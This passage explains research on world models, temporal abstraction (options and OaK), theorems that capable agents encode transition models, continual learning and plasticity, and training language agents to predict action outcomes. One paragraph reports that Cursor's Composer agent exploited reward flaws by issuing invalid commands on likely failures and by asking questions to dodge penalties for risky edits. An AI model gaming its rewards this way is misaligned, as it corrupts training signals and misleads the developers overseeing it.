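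In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed argues that an agent should build its own simulator from experience, because it can then correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails. If engineers build it, they have to notice and fix the errors. When the interviewer pointed to self-driving cars that learned mostly in simulation, Javed replied that many tasks would never have a team of engineers to build a simulator. The Pong results support his case for continued correction, but they also show that an agent may leave serious errors in its model as long as they don't affect its play.

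### Options: actions that last many steps

When people plan a trip to another city, they consider taking a train or a plane, without predicting each movement of their legs. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced *options* to represent such choices in reinforcement learning. An option is a way of behaving that lasts many steps and has a rule for when it ends.

An option has a starting condition, a policy for choosing actions, and a stopping condition. A 2025 lecture from McGill University explains these with a robot that can start an option when nothing is in front of it, then drives forward until it gets too close to an object. In the terminal, an agent might have an option for getting a broken program to start. The option would begin when the program crashes, use its policy to choose commands, and end when the program runs or the agent has tried 20 commands.

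A transition model can predict the result of a whole option at once. If an option lasts k steps, its value in the current state is

average of [R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏV(Sₖ)]

The model predicts the total reward along the way and the state Sₖ in which the option ends, but it doesn't have to predict the states in between. The terminal agent could learn that its repair option succeeds 80 percent of the time without knowing which commands it will need.

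Large steps also let fewer errors accumulate. A one-step model that is right 98 percent of the time gets ten steps in a row right about 82 percent of the time. Predicting directly where a ten-step option ends is more reliable if that prediction is right more often than this. Predicting the end may also be easier than predicting every step, since many paths can lead to the same end.

### OaK: an agent that sets its own subproblems

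In most work on options, researchers decide which ones an agent should have. Sutton wants the agent to discover them. His proposed design, OaK, is short for "options and knowledge", where knowledge means what the agent has learned about the results of its options. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Canadian institute Amii, lists five steps. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys, and The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) gives an account of it. A baby with a rattle could go through the steps like this:

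1. It forms a *feature*, a property of the state that it can recognise, such as the sound of the rattle.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, by shaking the rattle until it sounds.
4. It learns a model of the option, including how long the option takes and how often it works.
5. It uses the model to plan, for example by crawling to the rattle, picking it up and shaking it.

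The agent can then use its plans and options to find new features, from which it builds larger options. The steps run in parallel for as long as the agent operates. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 talk, the agent also ranks its features, sets subproblems only for the best ones, and tracks how useful each part has been.

An agent may learn harmful behaviour from a subproblem that ignores the main reward. For example, an agent that practises reaching a doorway as fast as possible may learn to walk through a fire. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the original reward in every subproblem and adds a bonus for ending in a state with the desired feature. In small grid worlds, options learned this way were more useful for planning than options from other kinds of subproblem. The study ran the steps from subproblem to planning one after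 another, and left for later work the task of running them all at once. It also left open how an agent should construct its features, which is the first step in OaK.

According to galtay's notes, Sutton thought some parts of OaK were finished and others only needed reliable continual learning, but for one category he had many ideas and no specific proposal. Hu reported that Sutton said in July 2026 that OaK could not yet be built and that general AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

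In the same talk, Sutton called it extremely narrow to build world models as low-level physics simulators, because he wants a transition model that lets an agent plan in large steps. He could not find out whether a job would make him happy by simulating every movement at the office for years. The criticism applies well to Dreamer 4, which predicts one twentieth of a second at a time. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 such steps. Dreamer 4's model can take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and in its predictions, items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

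Sutton's criticism applies less clearly to MuZero, which predicts only one action ahead at a time but whose internal state need not describe anything physical. He also leaves out an advantage of low-level prediction. Every frame of video gives the model a correct answer to check its prediction against, while an agent gets far fewer chances to learn whether a job made someone happy.

### Whether any system learns a model and plans with it

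Sutton went further in Sequoia Capital's interview, saying that AlphaGo could plan because its designers knew the rules of Go, and that programs for mathematics could plan because a proof checker gives the result of each step. But when an agent has to learn the model, he said, there are "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model", though he allowed that someone might find an odd counterexample.

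Taken literally, the claim is false, and MuZero is a clear counterexample. It learned how Go positions change, searched through possible futures with the learned model and played better than a person can. DreamerV3 is another if planning includes improving a policy on imagined steps. Sutton's own 1991 paper used "planning" that way, and his Dyna agent learned a model of a maze and planned with it, so counterexamples had existed for 35 years.

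Javed immediately narrowed it by adding, "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." He said that others build models of the next second or millisecond, whereas people's models are more abstract. He gave the example of elite athletes, who invent names for very specific things they do and sometimes do these things without naming them.

This version is much stronger, though its strength depends on what counts as an abstraction. MuZero learns an abstract description of the state without people specifying what it should contain, and DreamerV3 learns its own codes. But both predict what follows a single action, and neither invents longer actions, learns where they lead and plans with them. Text-based transition models can cover hours in one sentence, but the words they use for this came from people.

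The 2022 study of subproblems comes closer, because its agents learned options and planned with models of them. But they did this in small grid worlds, and they did not construct the features that the subproblems were based on. OaK has not met Javed's standard at scale either. Sutton said at MIT that he had no large examples to show, mainly because neural networks cannot yet keep learning reliably.

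## The proof that capable agents contain a transition model

MuZero and DreamerV3 have transition models because their designers built them in. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model. A robot that needs to know where a wall is can look again, and what it sees will be more up to date than any stored map. Brooks objected to the assumption, then common in AI, that an agent needs an objective model in which it identifies and tracks every object. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reports that he later remarked that critics often took him to oppose all representation.

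Other researchers had tried to prove the opposite. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But they proved only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same situation in the same way, which is also true of a policy that takes one action in every situation.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* and prove a stronger result. They show that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone can work out an approximate transition model from its choices, even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

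### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent sees the full state at every step. The transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. There are at least two actions, and the agent always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Each sub-goal is a set of states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or at any later time. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

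An agent has a failure rate of δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or alert the engineer 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

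|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The theorem has no conditions on the agent's design or training.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof treats the agent as a black box. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery drops from high to low in 30 percent of searches. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Search first. Then make 25 searches, each starting on a high battery, in which the battery drops at most k times.
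- Wait first. Then make 25 such searches in which the battery drops more than k times.

The first action only commits the robot to one alternative and does not count toward the 25 searches. After that, the robot can't influence how often the battery drops, so it should choose the more probable alternative. If k is 6, the chance of at most six drops is 34 percent, so a perfect robot waits first. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven drops is 51 percent, so it searches first. The observer tries each value of k, finds that the robot switches to searching first at 7, and estimates the probability of a drop as 7/25, or 0.28.

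The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. With δ = 0.2, the robot may pick the worse alternative if it is at least 80 percent as likely as the better one. The robot could then switch at either 7 or 8, so the estimate would be 0.28 or 0.32.

Each search takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one, so this goal has a depth of 51. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and result to build a complete transition model. The proof requires only that the agent be competent at goals of this kind.

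The bound follows from the standard deviation of the number of drops, which is √(NP(1 − P)) in N attempts. A perfect agent switches within one standard deviation of the average. Dividing this distance by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the formula for δ = 0.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 501 | 0.03 |
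| 0.5 | 0.75 | 51 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 201 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Deeper goals require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails. If an agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 201, its model must still be accurate to within 0.10 for a transition with probability 0.5.

The agent need not learn rare events. For a probability of 0.01 and a depth of 51, the largest possible error is twice the probability. Such an event most likely never happens in 25 attempts, so an agent that treated it as impossible would make the same choices as one that knew the true probability. An agent could therefore be good at fairly long tasks without learning that one of its actions causes a disaster one time in a hundred.

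### Agents that pursue only the next result

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals must all be achieved on the next step. Such an agent can be perfect without a transition model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Given two actions, it would choose the first whether their success rates were 90 and 20 percent or 30 and 20 percent.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about them from the agent's choices. This is compatible with Brooks's view. A robot that only has to avoid bumping into things on its next step may need good reflexes and no model, but such reflexes are not enough for an agent that must reach many different goals through long series of steps.

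### Hidden states, random choices and simpler goals

Most real agents see only part of the state, and many choose at random among several actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomize their choices, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent with a rate of one half could toss a coin between the two alternatives, so its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The error bound is also looser. For a transition with probability one half, a perfect agent and a depth of 51, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem.

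The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it depends on how the goals are defined. The goals concern the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random, so its only real decision is to judge which alternative is more likely. To judge this well, it must have information about the transition probabilities. If every state looks the same, it couldn't have got that information from its own observations.

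The result fails if the goals concern observations instead. Suppose a terminal agent's task is to delete a file, which is a goal about the true state of the machine. If its task is only to make the terminal print a success message, it may be able to do this perfectly without knowing whether any file has changed. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover from an agent with goals about observations. He also notes that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

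His third extension needs a less general agent. The original proof uses goals that allow a huge number of sequences, since seven drops can occur in 25 searches in many orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences. For example, the robot can choose between one search in which the battery drops and several in a row in which it doesn't. If the chance of a drop is 30 percent, a perfect robot prefers three searches without a drop (a 34 percent chance) to one with a drop, but it prefers one with a drop to four without (a 24 percent chance). We can infer from these two choices that the probability of a drop is between about 28 and 32 percent.

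### Agents that are good at some things

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent stays within its failure rate on every goal of the required kind. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed any allowed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

The researchers therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. If an agent is competent at goals whose difficulty depends only on a certain transition, its choices must encode that transition accurately, even if it does badly elsewhere. They tested this in a maze with 625 states, using an agent with an incomplete map. The agent consistently found near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door where it had passed their check, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper where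 it had failed. To run the check, they need to know the true transition probability in advance, or have a good estimate of it.

If an agent fails the check, Lu, Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about its model, because the agent may have a poor model or may plan badly with a good one.

### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random play. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with the least experience and goals of depth 10. It fell to 0.031 for agents with the most experience and goals of depth 200 or more. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

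But these agents already planned with an explicit transition model. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover one, but it isn't evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned only action values, which are predictions of future reward for each action in each state. In a maze with one goal, these values show how far each square is from the goal but don't distinguish between two squares at the same distance. Values for several goals can distinguish them, much as distances from several landmarks can identify a position on a map. The researchers searched for the transition model that best fitted an agent's values for all its goals.

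One set of agents learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Their values were rough, but the transition model recovered from them was very accurate. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside this model. These policies were nearly optimal at tasks the agents had never practised, including moving the joints at a chosen speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Larger networks may have improved both, so this does not show that the better models caused the better performance.

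The original agents had no policy for reaching a chosen speed, although their values contained enough information to produce one. Somebody else had to extract the model and plan with it. This illustrates the main objection to reading too much into the theorem, which is that an agent may not use information that an observer can recover from its choices. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent plans with it.

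An agent could satisfy the theorem without ever predicting anything if it looked up its actions in a table that listed the best action for every possible goal and history. An observer could still recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Such a table would be far too large for any realistic environment, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A transition model can be much more compact, which is a reason to expect a capable network to learn something like one, although the theorem does not prove that it must.

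### What the theorem means for language agents

The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, whether it learned from human text, from its own actions or from both. It also applies whether the agent consults a separate simulator or its policy has learned how the environment responds, a distinction Zhu draws between language agents.

Both sides can therefore use the theorem. If a language model trained only on human text reliably achieved a wide range of long goals in some environment, its policy would have to encode how that environment responds to actions. Sutton could no longer say that it only imitates people who have such knowledge. But a language agent that fails at long goals may lack a transition model, and the theorem gives no reason to think that text is enough to produce one. Failure doesn't show that the agent lacks a transition model either, since an agent may not use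 what it has learned, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

Success on long tasks is also limited evidence that an agent meets the theorem's conditions. An agent that repairs software over 60 turns may have achieved few sub-goals in the theorem's sense, since it can try a command, read the error and try another. The theorem requires the agent to choose well between alternatives before it sees how they turn out, which ordinary tests of language agents rarely measure.

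The theorem also covers only new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge, including which parts of a situation cause which others. They conclude that an agent must do some of its learning while it acts if its environment is too complex or unpredictable to model in advance. This supports Sutton's separate complaint that language models stop learning once people start using them.

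## Learning that continues after deployment

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so using the model doesn't change them. Sutton finds this strange, and told Sequoia Capital that until recently nobody needed the term *continual learning* because all learning was continual. The term now means changing a network's weights for as long as it is in use, with no separate training phase.

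### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Khurram Javed base their case on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Javed stated it more carefully in a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023*. He said that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function. One of their reasons is that the world contains other agents, and Javed argues that two equally complex systems can never model each other completely.

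An agent that cannot represent the best policy for the whole world has to use an approximation. Which approximation works best depends on the part of the world the agent is in, and nobody can know in advance which parts it will encounter. Sutton and Javed conclude that the agent should keep adjusting its approximation as it goes, which researchers call *tracking*. When Patel remarked that new employees become useful by learning about their company and its clients, Sutton answered that they are encountering their own part of the world, which no earlier training could have covered.

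Suppose a delivery company has a program that predicts how long each delivery will take but can store only one number. Deliveries take 10 minutes in the suburbs and 30 in the old town, and the company makes 100 deliveries in one district before moving to the other. A fixed prediction of 20 minutes is always wrong by 10, and no other fixed number does better on average. A program that moves its number halfway to the true time after each delivery is wrong by 20 minutes on the first delivery after a move, then by 10, then 5, and its error averages about 0.4 minutes over the 100 deliveries. Delivery times within each district stay the same, so continued learning helps only because the program is too small to store both times.

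But a frozen program could do even better with the fixed rule that the next delivery will take as long as the last one. It would make one 20-minute error after each move, for an average error of 0.2 minutes, and only its record of the last delivery would change. The argument therefore shows that something in the agent must change, but not that the weights must. A language model with frozen weights and a changing context can meet this requirement, as long as the context has room for the information it needs.

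In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically. They treat the agent as a small program inside a larger computation that also runs its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours, and in which patterns of cells can work as a computer. However large the agent gets, the environment that contains it has more capacity. The agent aims for *interactivity*, meaning behaviour that is complex but predictable from its past experience. In experiments, they measure how much lower an agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops.

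By this standard, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal, but the standard rewards agents for benefiting from further learning. An agent with a different aim might lose nothing by stopping. In the mathematical definition, an agent updates an "internal state". Lewandowski and colleagues suggest thinking of this state as a network's weights, but a memory would fit the definition too.

A small agent that updates constantly is still limited by its memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision maker with limited memory as the number of possible states of the world grows. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the loss from imperfect decisions shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the decision maker effectively ignores almost all possible states, whatever rule it uses to update its memory.

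Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can stay in its context, but he thinks the weights must be able to change as well. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because they relied on that sense, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. An agent may likewise find that something it has relied on since training is no longer true. This is the hardest case for a frozen network, which can adapt only in ways its training has prepared it for, though the analogy doesn't prove that weights must change.

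### The exchange on surprise

Sutton objected that surprises do not change a language model. Patel's second answer was that models adapt within their context. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, identify it as wrong and start again with another. Sutton repeated that the model makes no changes based on what happens.

In Patel's example, the model corrects its own reasoning, and no outside event contradicts it. A stronger example is the agent described earlier, which tries to install a package on a machine with no network connection. With weights w and history h, its prediction of the terminal's reply is p_w(o | h), which gives success a high probability. The error message then becomes part of a new history, h′. The next time the agent considers a download, its weights are still w, but its prediction is now p_w(o | h′), which should give failure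 a much higher probability.

Frozen networks can learn a good deal this way, as Lampinen and colleagues' networks did when they experimented on unfamiliar systems.

Patel is right that a model's predictions can change after a surprise, but the network stays the same, as Sutton says. If the agent starts a new session on the same machine without the earlier text, it will expect the download to succeed again. Javed doesn't count such changes in prediction as learning, though he described the mechanism to Sequoia Capital in much the same way as Patel. New context changes the model's state, and training has taught the model to use that state for its next prediction.

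### What context, notes and weights can hold

An agent that writes notes to a file and reads them later can carry an error from one session into the next without any change to its weights. Many assistants keep notes about their users in this way.

| | Context | Written memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hold | The exact text of a session | Whatever the agent can put into words | Facts, habits and skills, including ones that are hard to describe |
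| When a new event takes effect | At the next token | When the agent rereads its note | After the next training update |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends or the text gets too long | Until someone deletes it | Until later training overwrites it |
| Main weakness | Limited length | The agent has to find the right note | New training can damage old knowledge |

The software-repair agents in Zhang's survey used about 131,000 tokens per attempt, so a context of a million tokens would hold only seven complete attempts. Notes can summarise thousands of attempts, but the agent must guess what will matter later when it writes them, and each note it rereads takes up context.

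Sutton told Patel that what a continual learner picks up on the job, as an employee would, "just goes into the weights". Much of this could be kept in notes instead, such as a client's preferences or how a company handles invoices. Notes are less suited to skills. Sutton points out that nobody can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris", and Javed adds that copying another person's movements exactly would produce a different sound. But notes are easier to correct, because anyone can read them, while the effect of a single experience is hard to find among billions of weights.

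### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network learns from new examples, it can lose what it knew before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because different pieces of knowledge share the same weights.

Suppose the delivery program now has three weights, s, a and b. It predicts s + a minutes in the suburbs and s + b in the old town. After a long time in the suburbs, s is 10 and a and b are 0, so it correctly predicts 10 minutes there. Then the company moves to the old town, where deliveries take 30 minutes. Training raises s and b equally until they add up to 30, with s at 20 and b at 10. The program now predicts 20 minutes for the suburbs, although it has received no new data from there.

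Javed says that updating a whole model on one example damages its earlier knowledge in this way. Companies with many users can reduce the damage by training on large batches of varied data. Another common remedy is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Neither remedy suits an agent that has to learn from a single stream of experience as it arrives.

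Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. If the step size for s were a hundredth of b's, b would rise to about 19.8 and s only to about 10.2. The prediction for the suburbs would be off by 0.2 minutes instead of 10.

The agent has to learn which weights should move. Sutton published a method for this, called IDBD, in 1992. It applies to a predictor that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Each weight has a step size αᵢ, equal to e raised to the power βᵢ, and a running trace hᵢ of its recent changes. After a prediction error δ, the program makes these updates in order:

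βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ(1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢδxᵢ

θ sets how fast the step sizes change, and the program sets the bracket in the last line to zero if it is negative. Suppose the input is 1, the step size is 0.1, θ is 0.1 and the trace is zero. An error of 2 raises the weight by 0.2, and the trace becomes 0.2. If the next error is 1.5, the weight rises again, which suggests that the first change was too small, so the step size rises to about 0.103. If the next error is −1.5 instead, the step size falls to about 0.097. Over many examples, weights that respond mostly to noise end up with very small step sizes.

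This protects old knowledge only if past experience shows which weights should stay fixed. Javed therefore doubts that such methods could be added to a finished language model. He would train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with its weights.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning, whether or not it remembers anything useful. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) tested this with a long series of image-recognition tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, drawn from 1,000 kinds in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The network trained on 1,200 images for each task, going through them 250 times, and was then scored on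 200 new ones.

The tasks did not get harder over time, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting could not explain a fall in its scores. Networks got up to 88 percent of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained with standard backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight, scored only slightly better than a linear network, or worse. The linear network had no hidden layers and started afresh on every task.

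A second experiment kept the old classes and added new ones, five at a time, until there were 100. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

The researchers also used PPO, the reinforcement-learning method with a critic, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. An agent's own behaviour changes the data it learns from, so it can lose plasticity even in an environment that never changes.

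Many units in the networks had stopped responding to almost all inputs, and others had become too similar to one another. A new network's random weights give its units varied responses that training can build on, but prolonged training reduces that variety.

### How continual backpropagation works

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units. After each input or batch of inputs, the program does the following:

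1. It makes a prediction and adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It updates a usefulness score u for each hidden unit, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if later units give it little weight.
3. It finds the units old enough to replace. New units have a period of protection, 100 updates in the first experiment and 1,000 in the second.
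4. It multiplies the number of these units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running count. When the count passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the count.
5. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those weights. In the experiment with a growing number of classes, the replacement rate was 0.00001, or about one replacement every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

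The method eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and gave the best results on the series of paired tasks. With constant friction, the robot kept improving for the full 50 million steps, although this experiment also used L2 regularization, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

With L2 regularization alone, which adds no randomness, the network kept improving over at least 5,000 of the paired tasks. This complicates the claim in the paper's abstract that only methods that keep adding variety preserve plasticity indefinitely. L2 regularization worked less well for the robot, because its network's weights became too small for it to commit to good behaviour. Developers commonly shrink weights in a similar way when they train language models, so it is hard to predict how badly plasticity loss would affect those models. Dohare and colleagues did not test any language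 models because a systematic study would have cost too much, and they note that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks.

The experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting, because the researchers kept training the network on the old classes as new ones arrived. They did this to study plasticity separately.

These ideas belong to the first two of the 12 steps in Sutton and colleagues' Alberta Plan. The first step is continual learning from a fixed set of features, and it uses separate step sizes. The second adds the discovery of new features, which continual backpropagation does by creating random units and testing them through training. Sutton described this second step to Sequoia Capital as continual deep learning and called it almost the most important, because an agent that could do it could keep its transition model up to date. The later steps are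 mostly about planning and abstraction, and they lead to OaK. Every weight in OaK has its own learned step size, according to the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a talk Sutton gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### Language models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already updates language models from use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company used these choices as rewards in 2025. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

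0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 percent. To do this well, it has to judge whether the programmer will accept, and the programmer's response corrects that judgement. On a small scale, this is a language model that changes when its expectations fail.

Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect data for the next update, enough time for roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. These figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

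*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, in 2026. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs a set of tests on the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

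Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. At first the company discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

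Javed counts both Cursor models as examples of continual learning, but inefficient ones. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with "100,000 other people" over what it should learn. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would partly meet that goal. But Cursor's training signal is noisy and needs large batches, and one person's sessions would supply far less data.

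Updating a separate copy of the model for each user takes fewer computing resources if most weights stay frozen and only a small *adapter* learns. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many. Researchers have tried updating such adapters in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters as the models read a stream of text, using each piece once and storing none of it. An adapter that learns well under one learning rule may not adapt at all under plain gradient descent.

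When Sequoia's interviewer asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, Sutton pointed to all the new concepts a network forms while it becomes a language model. He wants that process to continue rather than happen only once.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that learn this way. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the company's long-term goal is to run a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that if 2,000 watts were enough today, 20 would be enough in ten years, provided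 that efficiency doubles every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency would improve only tenfold in five years.

The company says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Most reinforcement learning with deep networks stores and replays data. DreamerV3, for example, trains repeatedly on recorded experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* reports that programs that use each moment once and then discard it are often unstable or fail to learn. It calls this problem the "stream barrier" and introduces a family of algorithms, stream-x, to address it.

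Networks with an internal memory are also harder to train because a weight can contribute to an error many steps later. Real-time recurrent learning computes each weight's contribution exactly without storing the history, but it takes on the order of n⁴ operations per step for a network with n memory units. With 1,000 units, that is about a trillion operations per step.

Oak Lab's first research post is about step sizes and, as Constantin reports, compares IDBD and a version for whole networks, NetworkIDBD, with ordinary gradient descent on noisy experience. This tests one early part of the Alberta Plan and is far from a test of an agent that learns a model of its world and plans with it. Sutton hopes that combining separate step sizes with the creation of new units will make continual deep learning much better within a couple of years. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better,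 and he thinks this is why large companies with products to sell will not take the same path.

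## Training language agents to predict the results of their own actions

Several research groups have taken a less drastic approach than Oak Lab's. They start with a language model trained on human text, then train it on the results of its own actions. When an agent runs a command or clicks a button, the environment usually returns text, so developers can use the ordinary next-token loss to train the model to predict it. The same network then learns both to choose actions and to predict their results.

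This training answers part of Sutton's objection to language models, because the model predicts what its environment will do and a wrong prediction changes its weights. But the weights stop changing when training ends, so his complaint about continual learning still applies.

### Trying the actions an expert avoided

An agent that imitates an expert never finds out what other actions would have done. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, let the agent try some of them. For each situation in a set of expert demonstrations, a language model proposes several other actions, and the agent takes each one in the environment. Each trial records the state s, the action a and the next state s′, but no reward. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and get an error message, which a record of successful bookings would not contain. The trials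 outnumber the demonstrations by up to ten to one.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to predict the results of its own actions and of the expert's:

loss = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

The same network then learns to imitate the expert. Zhang and colleagues gave this method no more training steps than plain imitation.

The trials avoid the confounding in the hospital example. The model proposes its alternatives using only what it can see, so no hidden factor links its choice of action to the result.

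Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including household tasks, travel planning and web browsing. Learning to predict results beat imitation alone for every model in every environment. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on a question-answering task to 18.4 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8 to 60.2 percent. In WebShop, an agent that learned to predict results did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than an agent trained only by imitation did with all of them. When they then trained the agents with GRPO in three environments, those that had first learned to predict results still did better than those that had only imitated.

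In a second method, the model compares the results of its own action with those of the expert's action and explains why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. This worked best where a plan had to satisfy many conditions. In travel planning, it raised the largest model's success rate from 17.2 to 32.2 percent, while predicting results raised it to 25.0 percent. The explanations had to be based on real results to be useful. When the model had to justify the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on its explanations lowered the success rate in WebShop from 47.3 to 25.0 percent.

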